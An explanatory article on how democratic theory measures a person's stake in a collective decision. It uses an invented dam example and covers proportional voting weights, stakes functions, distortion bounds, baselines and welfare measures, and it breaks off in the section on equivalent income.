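# Measuring a person's stakes in a collective decision

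## What a stake in a decision is

In democratic theory, a person's stake in a collective decision is how much the decision affects them, regardless of which option they prefer. Stakes matter to the old question of who should take part in a decision. The usual answer is the members of the body that decides, as when the citizens of a state each get one vote on its affairs. The all-affected principle holds instead that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, whether or not they are members.

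Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Justinian Code of Roman law, that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. Many scholars credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. A resident might deserve a vote on a city's schools but not on its zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more voice. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

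Fung and Gray count a vote as one form of say, along with a right to speak at a council meeting, representation by a union, and a duty on decision makers to review a decision's effects on people before making it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the all-affected principle to AI systems that shape access to loans and university places. A narrower rival, the all-subjected principle, gives the vote to those whom the law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in this rival and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

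*Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* (Angell, 2024) defines a person as having a stake in a decision if at least one of the options would promote or frustrate their interests compared with the status quo, whichever option wins. Most theorists look at the options because counting only actual effects leads to a puzzle, raised by the political theorist Robert Goodin and retold in Lagerspetz's critique, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015). Suppose that approving a project would change only A's situation and rejecting it would change only B's. If only actual effects counted, A would have a right to vote if the project went ahead and B if it did not, so nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the vote was over.

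Under that repair, nearly everyone counts as possibly affected by nearly every decision, because any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepted the conclusion that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz replies that a principle with this result can no longer draw boundaries between groups of voters, which is what people wanted it for.

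### From whether to how much

One way out is to stop treating affectedness as a yes-or-no matter. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), a philosopher and an economist writing together, put forward the proportionality principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Anyone with a stake gets some power, and anyone without one gets none, so the principle settles who votes and how much each vote counts in one step. A remote and trivial effect then earns a remote and trivial say. (Trivial stakes can still add up. If eight billion people each had a millionth of the stake of someone who stood to lose everything, and all voted the same way, they would outweigh several thousand such people.)

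The all-affected principle requires only a test that sorts people into affected and unaffected, but applying the proportionality principle takes a measure of degree, because someone has to judge whether one person's stake is twice or half another's.

Angell borrows an argument for weighting influence by stakes from the political theorist Eva Erman. Giving equal influence to everyone affected above some threshold separates people whom a decision barely affects from those it doesn't affect, but gives them the same say as people it ruins. That is odd if being affected is what earns a say. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the point with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal would affect a different voter immensely and the other two slightly, and the voter with most at stake supports it while the other two oppose it. With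 equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and each voter loses the vote that matters most to them. If an immense effect carries a weight of, say, 10 and a slight one a weight of 1, each proposal passes by 10 to 2. The example works only if the large stake is bigger than the two small ones combined.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for their principle. The first is equal respect. People often argue straight from equal respect to equal votes, assuming without saying so that stakes are about equal. Where stakes are plainly unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care about the outcome overrule those with the most to lose, which doesn't seem respectful. The second is autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. If everybody had an equal vote on everything, autonomy would be equal but low, since each person would live under the rule of all the others. The third is good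 outcomes, since under certain assumptions a majority vote weighted by stakes picks the option that is best for society.

One of these grounds can fail without the others failing. Angell and Huseby base their own case for weighting on autonomy and distrust the argument from outcomes, because a badly off voter with a mistaken idea of justice may use the extra weight to elect someone who makes things worse. That objection doesn't apply to the other two grounds, because respect and autonomy are reasons to give people a say over what happens to them, including the freedom to use it badly.

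Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that citizens have comparable stakes in general elections, so proportionality means one person, one vote there. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Angell discusses, defends equal votes on similar grounds, because the members of a modern society depend on the same interlocking systems of provision and regulation and so have roughly equal stakes in how their common world goes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that every election so far has used unequal weights, one for members and zero for outsiders. They see the same pattern in local government, where the people of an area decide what concerns that area, and in individual rights. A person should have all the power over what they think, because no one else has a stake in it.

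Brighouse and Fleurbaey want power to rise with stakes, but not necessarily in exact proportion. For large electorates, they take voting weight as a good enough stand-in for power. In a small committee the two can differ. If one member has one vote and three others have two each, any two of the three can carry a motion with four of the seven votes. The single vote never changes a result, so its holder has a seventh of the weight but no power. Others reject proportion altogether. *Having enough of a say*, a 2025 article, sets out a rival view on which unequal power is objectionable when it leaves some people without enough of a say.

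### The dam

Large dams are a real example of very unequal stakes. In its 2000 report, the World Commission on Dams, an independent body, cited estimates that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. Planners had required participation in the decision for only 7 of the 34 dams in its survey that involved resettlement. The commission distinguished investors, who choose their risks and ask for higher returns in exchange, from displaced and downstream communities, who bear risks imposed by others. It concluded that the groups facing the greatest risk have the greatest stake and "must have a corresponding place at the negotiating table". This comes close to the proportionality principle, though the commission had in mind negotiation rather than weighted votes.

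An invented case makes the comparisons easier to follow. A region must decide whether to build a dam or leave the river as it is, and the decision would affect four people in quite different ways:

- A tenant farmer would lose home and land.
- A distant investor would gain a large sum.
- A downstream resident would gain cheap water but face a small risk of a deadly dam failure.
- A river guide would lose the work they had planned their life around, but would get an offer of better-paid work.

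Before anyone can say whose stake is largest, some things that resemble a stake have to come off the table.

Strong feeling is the thing most easily mistaken for a stake. A poet in the capital who has never seen the river may hate the dam more than the farmer does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify extra power. If it were, people could gain voting power by getting angrier. Lagerspetz would exclude, for example, a religious fundamentalist's distress at the thought of the neighbours' homosexual relationships. But feelings and stakes are not wholly separate. Angell imagines friends choosing a film, one of whom has nightmares for days after watching romantic comedies, and thinks this friend should have more say. The friend's strong preference is a sign of how the choice will affect them. Angell and Huseby also count an interest's importance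 to a person as part of how much a decision affects that person. The guide's grief at losing the river is therefore evidence about the guide's stake, but the poet's hatred of the dam needs more explanation before it can count as evidence.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives a harder case, in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice of spouse affects the disappointed suitors, perhaps for years, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, answers that only effects on a person's self-determination and self-development count, and that letting the suitors decide would override those interests in the person choosing. The answer is plausible, but it depends on a prior judgment about which effects a measure of stakes should include.

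Having a stake in a decision is different from being competent to make it. The engineer who knows best whether the dam will hold may live five hundred miles away and have no stake in it. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the scheme because knowing more gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should gain influence by persuading voters, except when everyone wants the same thing and the only question is how to get it. A farmer's small child understands nothing about the dam but may have as much at stake as the farmer, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have a trustee exercise the child's share of power.

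Contribution has a worse history as a measure of stakes. Lagerspetz reports that in Swedish and Finnish local elections before equal suffrage, a voter had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia sorted voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors, so the top two classes, some 13 to 20 percent of adult men, could dominate its politics. Defenders of these systems argued that people with more property had more at stake in public decisions. Lagerspetz calls this reasoning class ideology but internally consistent, and thinks it is awkward for anyone today who wants voting power to depend on people's interests.

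The old tax-based franchises are an awkward example, but the problem is how they measured stakes. A person's stake is how a decision affects them, which tax records don't measure. The farmer may pay almost no tax and still be about to lose everything they live on. Angell and Huseby likewise point out that a person can have a lot of money riding on a decision without having a strong interest in it, and the reverse. The old franchises do show how much depends on who chooses the measure, since the taxpayers of Prussia had good reason to favor one based on tax.

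### Size without direction

Finally, the size of a person's stake is separate from which option they prefer. The farmer stands to lose from the dam and the investor stands to gain, which indicates how each is likely to vote but not whose stake is larger. Two people can have equal stakes on opposite sides, and a person with a large stake can be unsure which side to take.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this distinction to answer the objection that if officials could measure everyone's stake precisely enough to weight the votes, they would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that stakes give the size of people's interests but not their direction. Officials often know roughly who has a large stake in a choice without knowing what those people want, and they learn that from the vote.

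The strength of the reply depends on how the officials learned the size of the farmer's stake. If they worked out how well the farmer's life would go with and without the dam and took the difference, they already know which is better for the farmer. The reply works when the evidence is rougher. It may be obvious that a reservoir will upend life for every household in a valley, but it may take a ballot to find out which households would rather take compensation and leave. In most real decisions, only rough evidence of this kind is available, so the reply applies widely. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also offer a second defence, that people have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised as able to, which a calculation on their behalf would not satisfy even if it were correct.

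Lagerspetz raises a different worry, that weighted voting requires agreement on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much, and how to balance them fairly, which are the things people fight about in politics. The dam's developers will say that the guide loses nothing, having been offered a better job. The guide will disagree, and there is no neutral office to settle the dispute. This is a strong argument against letting officials set voting weights by formula, but a weaker one against the idea that larger stakes deserve more consideration. *Proportionality in its place* (2025) explores one way to keep that idea without weighted ballots. Citizens first make claims, based partly on their own interests, and then judge everyone's claims, weighting each by how much the decision affects the claimant. They would still need some idea of what makes one stake larger than another.

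Measures of a person's stake in a decision fall into three competing families. A welfare-based measure depends on how much the decision changes how well the person's life goes. An interest-based measure depends on which of the person's interests are at issue, how important they are and how much the decision affects them. An autonomy-based measure depends on how much the decision changes the person's ability to choose and pursue a life of their own. These measures rank the stakes of the farmer, the investor, the resident and the guide differently.

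## How the difference between options becomes one number

Any measure of stakes goes through the same steps, whether it measures welfare, interests or autonomy. Someone lists the options. Each person then gets a score for each option, on a scale where a difference of 60 points means as much for one person as for another. A rule turns each person's scores into a single number, the size of that person's stake. Finally, the stakes are converted into voting weights or some other form of influence.

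With only two options, the rule is simple. The stake is the absolute difference between the two scores, meaning the difference with any minus sign dropped. Dropping the sign is what removes the direction of the stake and leaves its size. The dam can serve as an example, with invented scores out of 100:

| | River stays | Dam | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Investor | 70 | 80 | 10 |
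| Resident | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Guide | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Total score | 260 | 210 | |

A different measure would change the numbers in the table but not the arithmetic. If each person had one vote and used it for the option with the higher score, the vote would tie two to two. If they had votes in proportion to their stakes, the river would win by 75 to 25.

### The weighted-majority theorem

The river also has the higher total score, and this is no coincidence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem about it. Let I(x) stand for how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a rising function that can give priority to people who are worse off. Suppose that in a choice between x and y each person's vote has a weight of |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, and that everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better. Then weighted majority voting ranks the options by the sum of f(I)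 over all the people. (In the dam example, f(I) is just I, so the scores go in as they are.)

The people who vote for x are those who do better with x, and their combined weight equals what they gain from having x instead of y. The combined weight of the votes for y equals what the other voters lose from having x. So if x wins, the gains are larger than the losses, which proves that x has the higher total. In the dam example, the river wins by 50 votes, which is also the gap between the two totals, 260 and 210.

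The argument works for any pair of options, so pairwise votes on a long list of options follow the order of the totals. The results can't go round in a circle, as those of ordinary majority votes sometimes do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are modest about this result, since economists already knew that comparing gains and losses between people gets rid of many voting paradoxes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add a way to build that comparison, previously part of a planner's calculation, into the votes themselves.

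The theorem requires that scores be comparable between people and that the weights match their real stakes. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013), a book-length study of the weighted majority rule, adds two conditions. First, everyone with a stake has to vote, which small children, animals and future people can't do unless someone votes on their behalf. Second, the list of options has to be given in advance. Weighted voting finds the best option on the list, so it can't select a better one that an influential group has kept off.

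The condition that looks least realistic, that people vote for their own interests, can be loosened. Berndt Rasmussen shows that the result still holds if some or all voters correctly vote for the common good instead, because switching to the common good can only move weight toward the option that was already going to win. Voting for somebody else's interests, however, can make the worse option win. Suppose the farmer selflessly considers only the other three people. Their scores add up to 190 with the dam and 180 without it, so the farmer votes for the dam, which wins by 85 to 15 even though it is worse for the four of them together. The farmer's loss, which the farmer's weight was meant to represent, no longer counts against the dam. The same can happen when a voter with a large stake votes for the good of their family.

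### Weight and power

In the dam example, as in a small committee, power isn't proportional to voting weight. The farmer has 60 of the 100 votes and so decides the matter alone, and the other three can't change the result with their 40.

This is correct as far as outcomes go. The farmer's gain or loss is larger than everyone else's combined, so whichever option is better for the farmer has the higher total. But the theorem supports proportional weights, not proportional power, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a strict rule about power would often be impossible to follow. If two voters have stakes of 60 and 40, an ordinary voting rule can't divide power in that proportion, because either one of them decides alone or a change needs both and they have equal power.

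A lottery could make each person's power exactly proportional to their stakes. If the region drew one vote at random, with each person's chance of being drawn equal to their share of the stakes, the farmer would decide 60 percent of the time and the guide 15 percent. But the region would then run a one in four risk of getting the dam. So the theorem supports only one of the three grounds that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give for proportionality, the one about good outcomes. Anyone who cares about the principle because people should have some control over what happens to them has a reason to look at power as well as weight, at least in small groups.

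### Three options or more

Suppose Dana scores three options 1, 1 and 0, and Eli scores them 1, 0 and 0. It isn't obvious whether Dana, with two good options and one bad one, has more at stake than Eli, with one good option and two equally bad ones. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, use this pair of scores to show why the simple difference between scores stops working when there are more than two options. They call any rule that turns a list of scores into one number a stakes function. They require only that the number stay the same when the scores are shuffled among the options, because a person's stakes don't depend on which options they prefer.

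Three such functions come up most often in their work. The range is a person's highest score minus their lowest, the maximum is the highest score, and the sum is the total of all the scores. They derive a fourth function from a model of how people would spread a limited budget of votes over several elections. It is the score of the favorite option minus the average score of the others.

| Stakes function | Dana (1, 1, 0) | Eli (1, 0, 0) |
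|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |
| Favorite minus average of the others | 0.5 | 1 |

Depending on which of the four functions is used, Dana and Eli have equal stakes, Dana has twice Eli's, or Eli has twice Dana's. All four functions seem reasonable at first.

Unlike the range, the maximum and the sum depend on where the scale has its zero. Adding 10 points to all of Dana's scores doesn't change how the decision affects Dana. The range stays at 1, but the maximum rises from 1 to 11 and the sum from 2 to 32. Someone who gives every option a score of 100 has a maximum of 100, even though the decision makes no difference to them. The maximum is sensible only if zero has a meaning. For example, if each person's worst option counts as zero, the maximum is the same as the range.

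Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not answer the question about Dana and Eli, because they think stakes belong to pairs of options. Call the options A, B and C. Dana has a stake of 1 in A against C and in B against C, but none in A against B. Eli has a stake of 1 in A against B and in A against C, but none in B against C. Once these stakes are listed, there is nothing left to find out about who has more at stake overall. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an average misdescribes every comparison it covers. If a person cares a great deal about A against B and hardly at all about B against C, calling this a medium stake in the whole decision gets both comparisons wrong.

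The range has the same fault, but it is more dangerous here because a single terrible option can inflate the range. Suppose the region is choosing between leaving the river alone and building a small dam. The farmer scores these at 80 and 50, and a shopkeeper in the nearby town scores them at 50 and 52, so the farmer's stake is fifteen times the shopkeeper's. Then someone adds a third option, a giant dam that would flood the town, which the shopkeeper scores at 0 and the farmer at 45. The shopkeeper's range rises from 2 to 52, and the farmer's from 30 to 35. If officials weight votes by range, the shopkeeper now has more say than the farmer over whether to build the small dam, because of an option that perhaps nobody wants. Measured pair by pair, their stakes in the small dam are still 30 for the farmer and 2 for the shopkeeper. In politics, the people who write the list of options could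 add terrible ones on purpose.

A single weight per person can also bring back the circular majorities that the theorem rules out. Berndt Rasmussen gives an example in which three friends decide about dinner:

| | Abby | Beth | Charlie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Go out | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Order a delivery | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three friends prefer cooking to going out, two prefer going out to a delivery, and two prefer a delivery to cooking, so with one vote each there is no winner. With separate weights for each pair, a delivery beats each of the other options by three votes to two, which is the right answer if the aim is the highest total. If each friend instead had one weight for the whole evening, equal to their range, Abby and Beth would have 2 votes each and Charlie 3. Any two could still outvote the third, so there would again be no winner.

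Accuracy is a strong reason to measure each person's stake in every pair of options, but doing so takes a lot of work. Five options make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this may be tedious and offer the principle as a guideline for cases where nobody can apply it in full.

Holding several votes also lets people vote strategically. In another of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, three friends vote on where to eat and then on which film to watch. One has 5 points at stake in the meal and 1 in the film, another has 1 in the meal and 5 in the film, and the third has 5 in each. If everyone votes sincerely, each of the first two loses the vote they care about by 6 to 5. So these two agree that each will vote against their own slight preference to help the other. Each then goes from 1 point to 5, while the third friend goes from 10 to 0, and the group's total falls from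 12 to 10. The deal serves the two friends' interests over the whole evening, but each votes against their interests in one of the two votes, and the theorem requires people to vote for their interests in every vote.

### How much a rough weight can achieve

Flanigan and colleagues ask how much good one rough figure per person can do, since that may be what officials have in practice. Their example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has proposed allowing taller buildings to get more affordable housing. They imagine a referendum in which 10 percent of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, with 100 units at stake each. The other 90 percent are homeowners worried about property values, with 1 unit at stake each. If votes count equally, the proposal loses nine to one. For every hundred residents, the renters then miss out on 1,000 units of benefit, while the homeowners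 avoid losing 90. If votes are weighted by stakes, the renters have 1,000 of every 1,090 votes, or about 92 percent.

The exact figures hardly affect the result here. If officials had put each renter's stake at 10 instead of 100, the renters would still have had 100 votes against 90.

Flanigan and colleagues state the general result using a measure called distortion. For a given voting rule, distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total score to the winner's total score, over every possible set of voters and scores. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 5 means that the winner may be only a fifth as good as the best. Without information about stakes, any rule that doesn't use chance has unbounded distortion. The housing example shows why, since the ballots would be the same if the renters had a million units at stake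 instead of 100.

Weighting votes by stakes can bring this down from infinity to at most m, the number of options. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins, achieves this bound with either the maximum or the range as the weight. If the weight is the maximum, each voter's weight is the score they give their favorite option. The total weight is then what everybody would get if each person could have their own favorite, and no single option can give them more. The winner's first-place votes carry at least 1/m of that total weight, so the people who cast them get at least that much from the winner. The best option is therefore at most m times as good as the winner.

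This guarantee is modest, since with five options the winner might be only a fifth as good as the best. But Flanigan and colleagues show that no single number per person can do much better, because of the puzzle about Dana and Eli. Suppose half the voters rank A first, C second and B last, and the other half rank B first, C second and A last. They might all be like Dana and be just as happy with C as with their favorite, or all be like Eli and get nothing from C. In each case all the voters have equal stakes, whatever the stakes function, so the weights change nothing, and the ballots are the same in both cases. Electing C may therefore mean choosing something worthless to everybody, while electing A or B may mean choosing something half as good as C. In general, no rule that avoids chance can get the distortion below m − 1, whichever stakes function it uses. With two options that limit is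 1, meaning no loss, which fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. Rules that choose partly by lottery can do better, with a distortion on the order of the square root of m.

Using the sum as the stakes function makes the guarantee for plurality much weaker, on the order of m squared. A person who would be happy with nearly every option has a large sum, so this function gives extra weight to people who have little to lose from the decision.

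Most other familiar voting rules gain no guarantee from stakes weighting, because they can elect an option that nobody ranks first. If all the voters are like Eli, that option is worth nothing to anyone. These results describe the worst possible case, so they aren't a reason to prefer plurality in general, and Flanigan and colleagues say that the other rules may do well in typical cases. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models voters who rank options with some randomness, so that better options are more likely, but not certain, to come first. In that model, plurality does much worse than two rules that use the whole ranking: Borda, which gives points for each place, and Copeland, which counts head-to-head wins. When many equally good candidates split the vote under plurality, one with concentrated but low total support can win. That study doesn't weight votes by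 stakes, but weighting wouldn't prevent the splitting if everyone's stakes were equal.

The most useful finding for practice is that if officials overestimate some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ, the distortion gets worse by at most the same factor. This is because, for functions like the range and the maximum, overestimating a person's stake threefold has the same effect on the election as correctly weighting someone whose scores are three times as high. The result also covers underestimates, because only relative weights count. With three options and stakes that are wrong by up to a factor of two, plurality weighted by range has a distortion of at most 6. That bound is weak but finite, and in a lopsided case like the housing vote, getting the order of magnitude right is enough to get the decision right.

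### Compared with what?

A stake is measured as a difference from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change its size. When people measure stakes between two options at a time, each option is the baseline for the other. Reducing a longer list of options to a single number requires choosing a baseline. The range uses the person's worst option, and Angell's definition uses the status quo.

Suppose the region has already decided to build a dam and is now choosing between two sites, both of which would flood the farm. The farmer scores the status quo at 80 and each site at 20. The farmer's stake is 60 if each site is compared with the status quo, but zero if the sites are compared with each other. Zero seems right for this decision, since the farmer's large stake was in whether to build the dam, which is already settled. Using the status quo as the baseline would give the farmer many votes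 on a choice that makes no difference to the farm.

But the zero is fair only if the farmer's 60 points counted when the region decided to build. If the developers never listed leaving the river alone as an option, the pairwise baseline would hide the largest loss. The baseline is therefore only as good as the list of options. Comparing each option with the status quo is a useful check on that list because it shows when every option would be a disaster for someone.

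The status quo can be a poor baseline because it may not last. If floods will take the farm within a few years anyway, it is better to compare the dam with what would happen without it than with the farmer's present life, though this usually means estimating something uncertain. The status quo can also be unjust. A landlord who stands to lose an illegal privilege has a large stake compared with the status quo, but whether that loss should count in full is a moral question that can't be answered with a formula.

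Angell and Huseby think Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes against a baseline of justice, so that a person's stake is the gap between how well off they are and how well off they should be as a matter of justice. They object that two people who are equally well off would then have equal stakes in every decision, even one that would ruin one of them and barely affect the other. This is a convincing objection to a baseline of justice, but it doesn't fit the formula in the theorem. There, a person's stake is the difference between their situations under two options, and the function f affects only how much that difference counts. If the decision changes nothing for someone, their stake is zero, however unjustly they are treated.

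### Absolute stakes or equal allowances

Angell and Huseby would set a person's voting weight equal to that person's share of the total effect on everybody. The farmer, with 60 of the 100 points at stake in the dam, would have 60 percent of the votes. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ratios between people, so the farmer still has six times the investor's weight. Someone strongly affected by many decisions has a lot of weight in each of them.

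Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power, which they could spread over all the decisions that affect them, with more going to the decisions where they have more at stake. Each person's stake in a decision would thus be divided by their total stakes across all decisions. Angell and Huseby call this the equal quantum criterion. Suppose the farmer has 60 points at stake in the dam and 20 in the closure of a school, while a retired clerk has 6 and 2. If votes are weighted by absolute stakes, the farmer has ten times the clerk's weight on both questions. With equal allowances, each puts three quarters of their voting power on the dam and a quarter on the school, so they have equal weight on both.

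Goodin and Tanasoca's reason is democratic equality. They think that someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States should be able to vote in both places, but that having more interests shouldn't give a person more votes in total. Otherwise people with a lot of property would collect votes wherever they invested. Angell and Huseby rely on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's point that equal votes are appropriate only when stakes are equal. They accept that their view would give some rich people more total influence, along with anyone else who has many or strong interests. But they don't expect the rich to dominate, since other people's interests in housing, nature or a traditional way of life count as well.

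Angell and Huseby also use an example to argue against equal allowances. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and their lives are about equally autonomous. Both fall in love with someone in Australia and start travelling there, which gives them an interest in Australian rules on borders and dual citizenship. Goodin and Tanasoca measure a person's allowance by power over the world, and France is more powerful than Sweden. On this measure, Albert has already used more of his allowance than Brita, so his vote in Australia should count for less. But Australian border rules affect his life just as much as hers. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, because it equalizes voting power for its own sake, without regard to what people want the power for.

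The case is a good objection to allowances measured in power over the world, though Angell and Huseby admit that it is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure a state's power. A simpler version, which gives everyone the same number of votes to spend without measuring any state's power, would treat Albert and Brita alike, but it would still give the farmer and the clerk equal weight on the dam. The deeper objection to equal allowances is that they show which decisions matter most to a person, but not how much all of those decisions matter compared with what is at stake for other people.

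When voters can save votes for later decisions, how they use them reveals their relative stakes, so nobody has to measure those stakes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies a system in which each voter gets a stock of votes to use over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority that would lose every ordinary vote can save its votes for the issues it cares about most and win some of them.

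Flanigan and colleagues analyze a similar scheme, in which voters divide a budget of voting weight among several elections held together, and each extra unit of weight in one election uses more of the budget than the last. If voters rank the options honestly, have no idea how others will vote, and believe that their chance of being decisive rises in proportion to the weight they use, they will weight each election in proportion to their stake in it, as measured by the fourth stakes function. With plurality voting, the distortion in each election is then at most δ times m squared, where δ is now the ratio between the largest and the smallest total stakes that any voter has across all the elections. The guarantee therefore weakens as the totals become more unequal. If everyone's totals are equal, δ is 1, and equal budgets serve the same purpose as absolute stakes.

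This suggests choosing the set of elections so that the totals come out roughly equal. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a city ballot with one question about public transport, which matters most to people without cars, and another about where to repair potholes, which matters most to drivers. But some drivers also live beside the planned transit stops and have a lot at stake in both. Balancing their stakes takes a third question, which may upset the balance between the first two groups. To choose the questions well, the city would also need a fair idea of how much each group has at stake in each one, and the allowances were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

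## Measuring stakes by welfare

On a welfare-based measure, a person's stake in a decision is the difference it makes to how well their life goes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think of stakes this way, in terms of human flourishing rather than money. Scoring stakes by welfare requires deciding what welfare consists of, and then finding a unit for comparing, say, a farmer's loss with an investor's gain.

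### Experience, desire and objective goods

Theories of welfare fall into three groups in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*: hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists think that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham would have scored each experience by its intensity and duration. If losing the farm makes the farmer feel worse by 4 points on a ten-point scale for five years, the farmer loses 20 point-years. If the dam's profits make the investor feel better by half a point for ten years, the investor gains 5 point-years, so the farmer's stake is four times as large. Awkwardly for this view, a faint pleasure can add up to any total if it lasts long enough. Bentham would have to prefer the life of a barely conscious oyster to a full human life if the oyster lived for enough centuries.

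Hedonism also implies that only experience affects a person's welfare. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like without their knowing they are connected to it. If the region flooded the farm but connected the farmer to this machine, so that farming seemed to continue as before, a hedonist would have to say that the farmer had lost nothing. Most people find that hard to believe, although hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable.

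Desire theories make welfare depend on whether people get what they want. The farmer wants to farm, not just to have the experience of farming, so the machine doesn't satisfy that desire. These theories are popular in large part because of economists, who could observe people's choices but not their pleasures. Deciding which desires to count is difficult. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which a free supply always satisfies. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, a decision to addict everyone would look like a great benefit. Going by people's preferences about their lives as a whole is more plausible, since most people would rather not be addicts. A desire-based measure of stakes also has to leave out desires about other people's lives. Otherwise the poet in the capital would gain a stake in the dam just by wanting the river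 to stay undammed.

Objective list theories name things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The philosopher John Finnis lists knowledge, play and sociability among others, and Martha Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and control over one's environment. To get a score, someone rates the person's life on each item and takes a weighted sum of the ratings. Choosing the weights is hard. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, know of no ready-made theory that supplies them, and most applied indexes use a simple weighted average. Critics find such lists elitist, because a good can raise a person's score even if that person neither enjoys nor wants it. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting a good only if the person wants or enjoys it.

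The farmer has a large stake in the dam under all three kinds of theory. The theories are more likely to differ on the stake of the guide, who prefers the river to a better-paid job but might turn out to enjoy the job.

### Comparing one person with another

Some economists doubt that anyone can compare welfare between people. Weighting votes by stakes requires comparing one person's gain or loss with another's, which seems even harder than comparing how well off the two people are.

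Adler and Decancq argue that the doubt goes too far. They treat welfare as depending on a person's circumstances, such as income and health, and on the person's preferences. Two people with the same circumstances and preferences are equally well off, because nothing else could make one life better than the other. This also allows us to compare improvements in different people's lives. Suppose that moving from a flat to a house would improve Stacey's life more than a pay rise would. Thom is about to get a pay rise, and his circumstances and preferences before and after it would match Stacey's before and after hers. Stacey's move would then be a bigger improvement than Thom's pay rise.

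Real people rarely match so closely. For other cases, Adler and Decancq's main rule is that a person has more welfare in the circumstances they prefer. They would first correct preferences that rest on misinformation or inconsistency, and perhaps sadistic ones too. This rule can show which option is better for the guide, but a practical scale needs something more to show whether the guide's loss is larger than the investor's gain.

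### Willingness to pay

A person's willingness to pay for an option is the most money they would give up to get it. Economists estimate it from what people spend on similar things or from surveys. This measure makes people's stakes comparable by counting each dollar equally, whoever has it.

Suppose the dam would earn the investor $200,000 a year, so he or she would pay up to that amount each year to have it built. The resident would pay $2,000 a year to have it built. To stop it, the farmer would pay $24,000 a year out of an income of $32,000, and the guide would pay $8,000. If votes are proportional to these sums, the dam wins by 202 to 32, and the investor has 85 percent of the votes.

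The investor's figure is so large because willingness to pay reflects how much money a person has as well as how much the option matters to them. The farmer is offering three quarters of their income, and could not offer more than $32,000 even to avoid ruin. The investor has an income of $1 million a year and would barely notice losing $24,000.

Asking how much money the farmer would accept to leave helps a little, because income doesn't limit the answer. The farmer might refuse to leave for less than $60,000 a year, or for any sum. But asking this assumes that the farmer has a right to stay, which may be part of what the region is deciding. It also still treats a dollar as worth the same to the investor as to the farmer.

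### Quality-adjusted life-years

Health economists often use a scale that doesn't involve money, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). It multiplies each year of life by a weight for health, from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. The scale makes people comparable by counting a healthy year the same for everyone, rich or poor. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes QALYs as roughly a measure of how healthy a person is, but people often use them to stand in for welfare.

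If losing the farm leaves the farmer depressed for five years, with each year weighted 0.7 instead of 0.9, the farmer loses 1 QALY. If the resident faces a one in a thousand chance of losing 40 healthy years in a dam failure, the expected loss is 0.04 QALYs. The investor and the guide stay healthy, so neither has any stake by this measure.

Measuring stakes in QALYs removes the investor's advantage, but it also leaves out much of what the others have at stake. The farmer's home matters only through the farmer's depression, and the guide's work doesn't matter at all. The resident wants the dam built but appears to lose from it, because the measure includes the risk but not the cheap water. QALYs are a poor scale of stakes for decisions about how people live, though a reasonable one for decisions mostly about health and survival.

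### Equivalent income

Equivalent income is meant to measure welfare in money while also counting everything else people care about. It sets a reference level, such as perfect health, for the parts of life other than income. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with the reference level, they would find exactly as good as their actual life. For example, someone who earns $40,000 and has chronic back pain might find a life with $30,000 and no pain just as good. Their equivalent income is then $30,000, and the $10,000 difference is the most they would pay to be rid of the pain.

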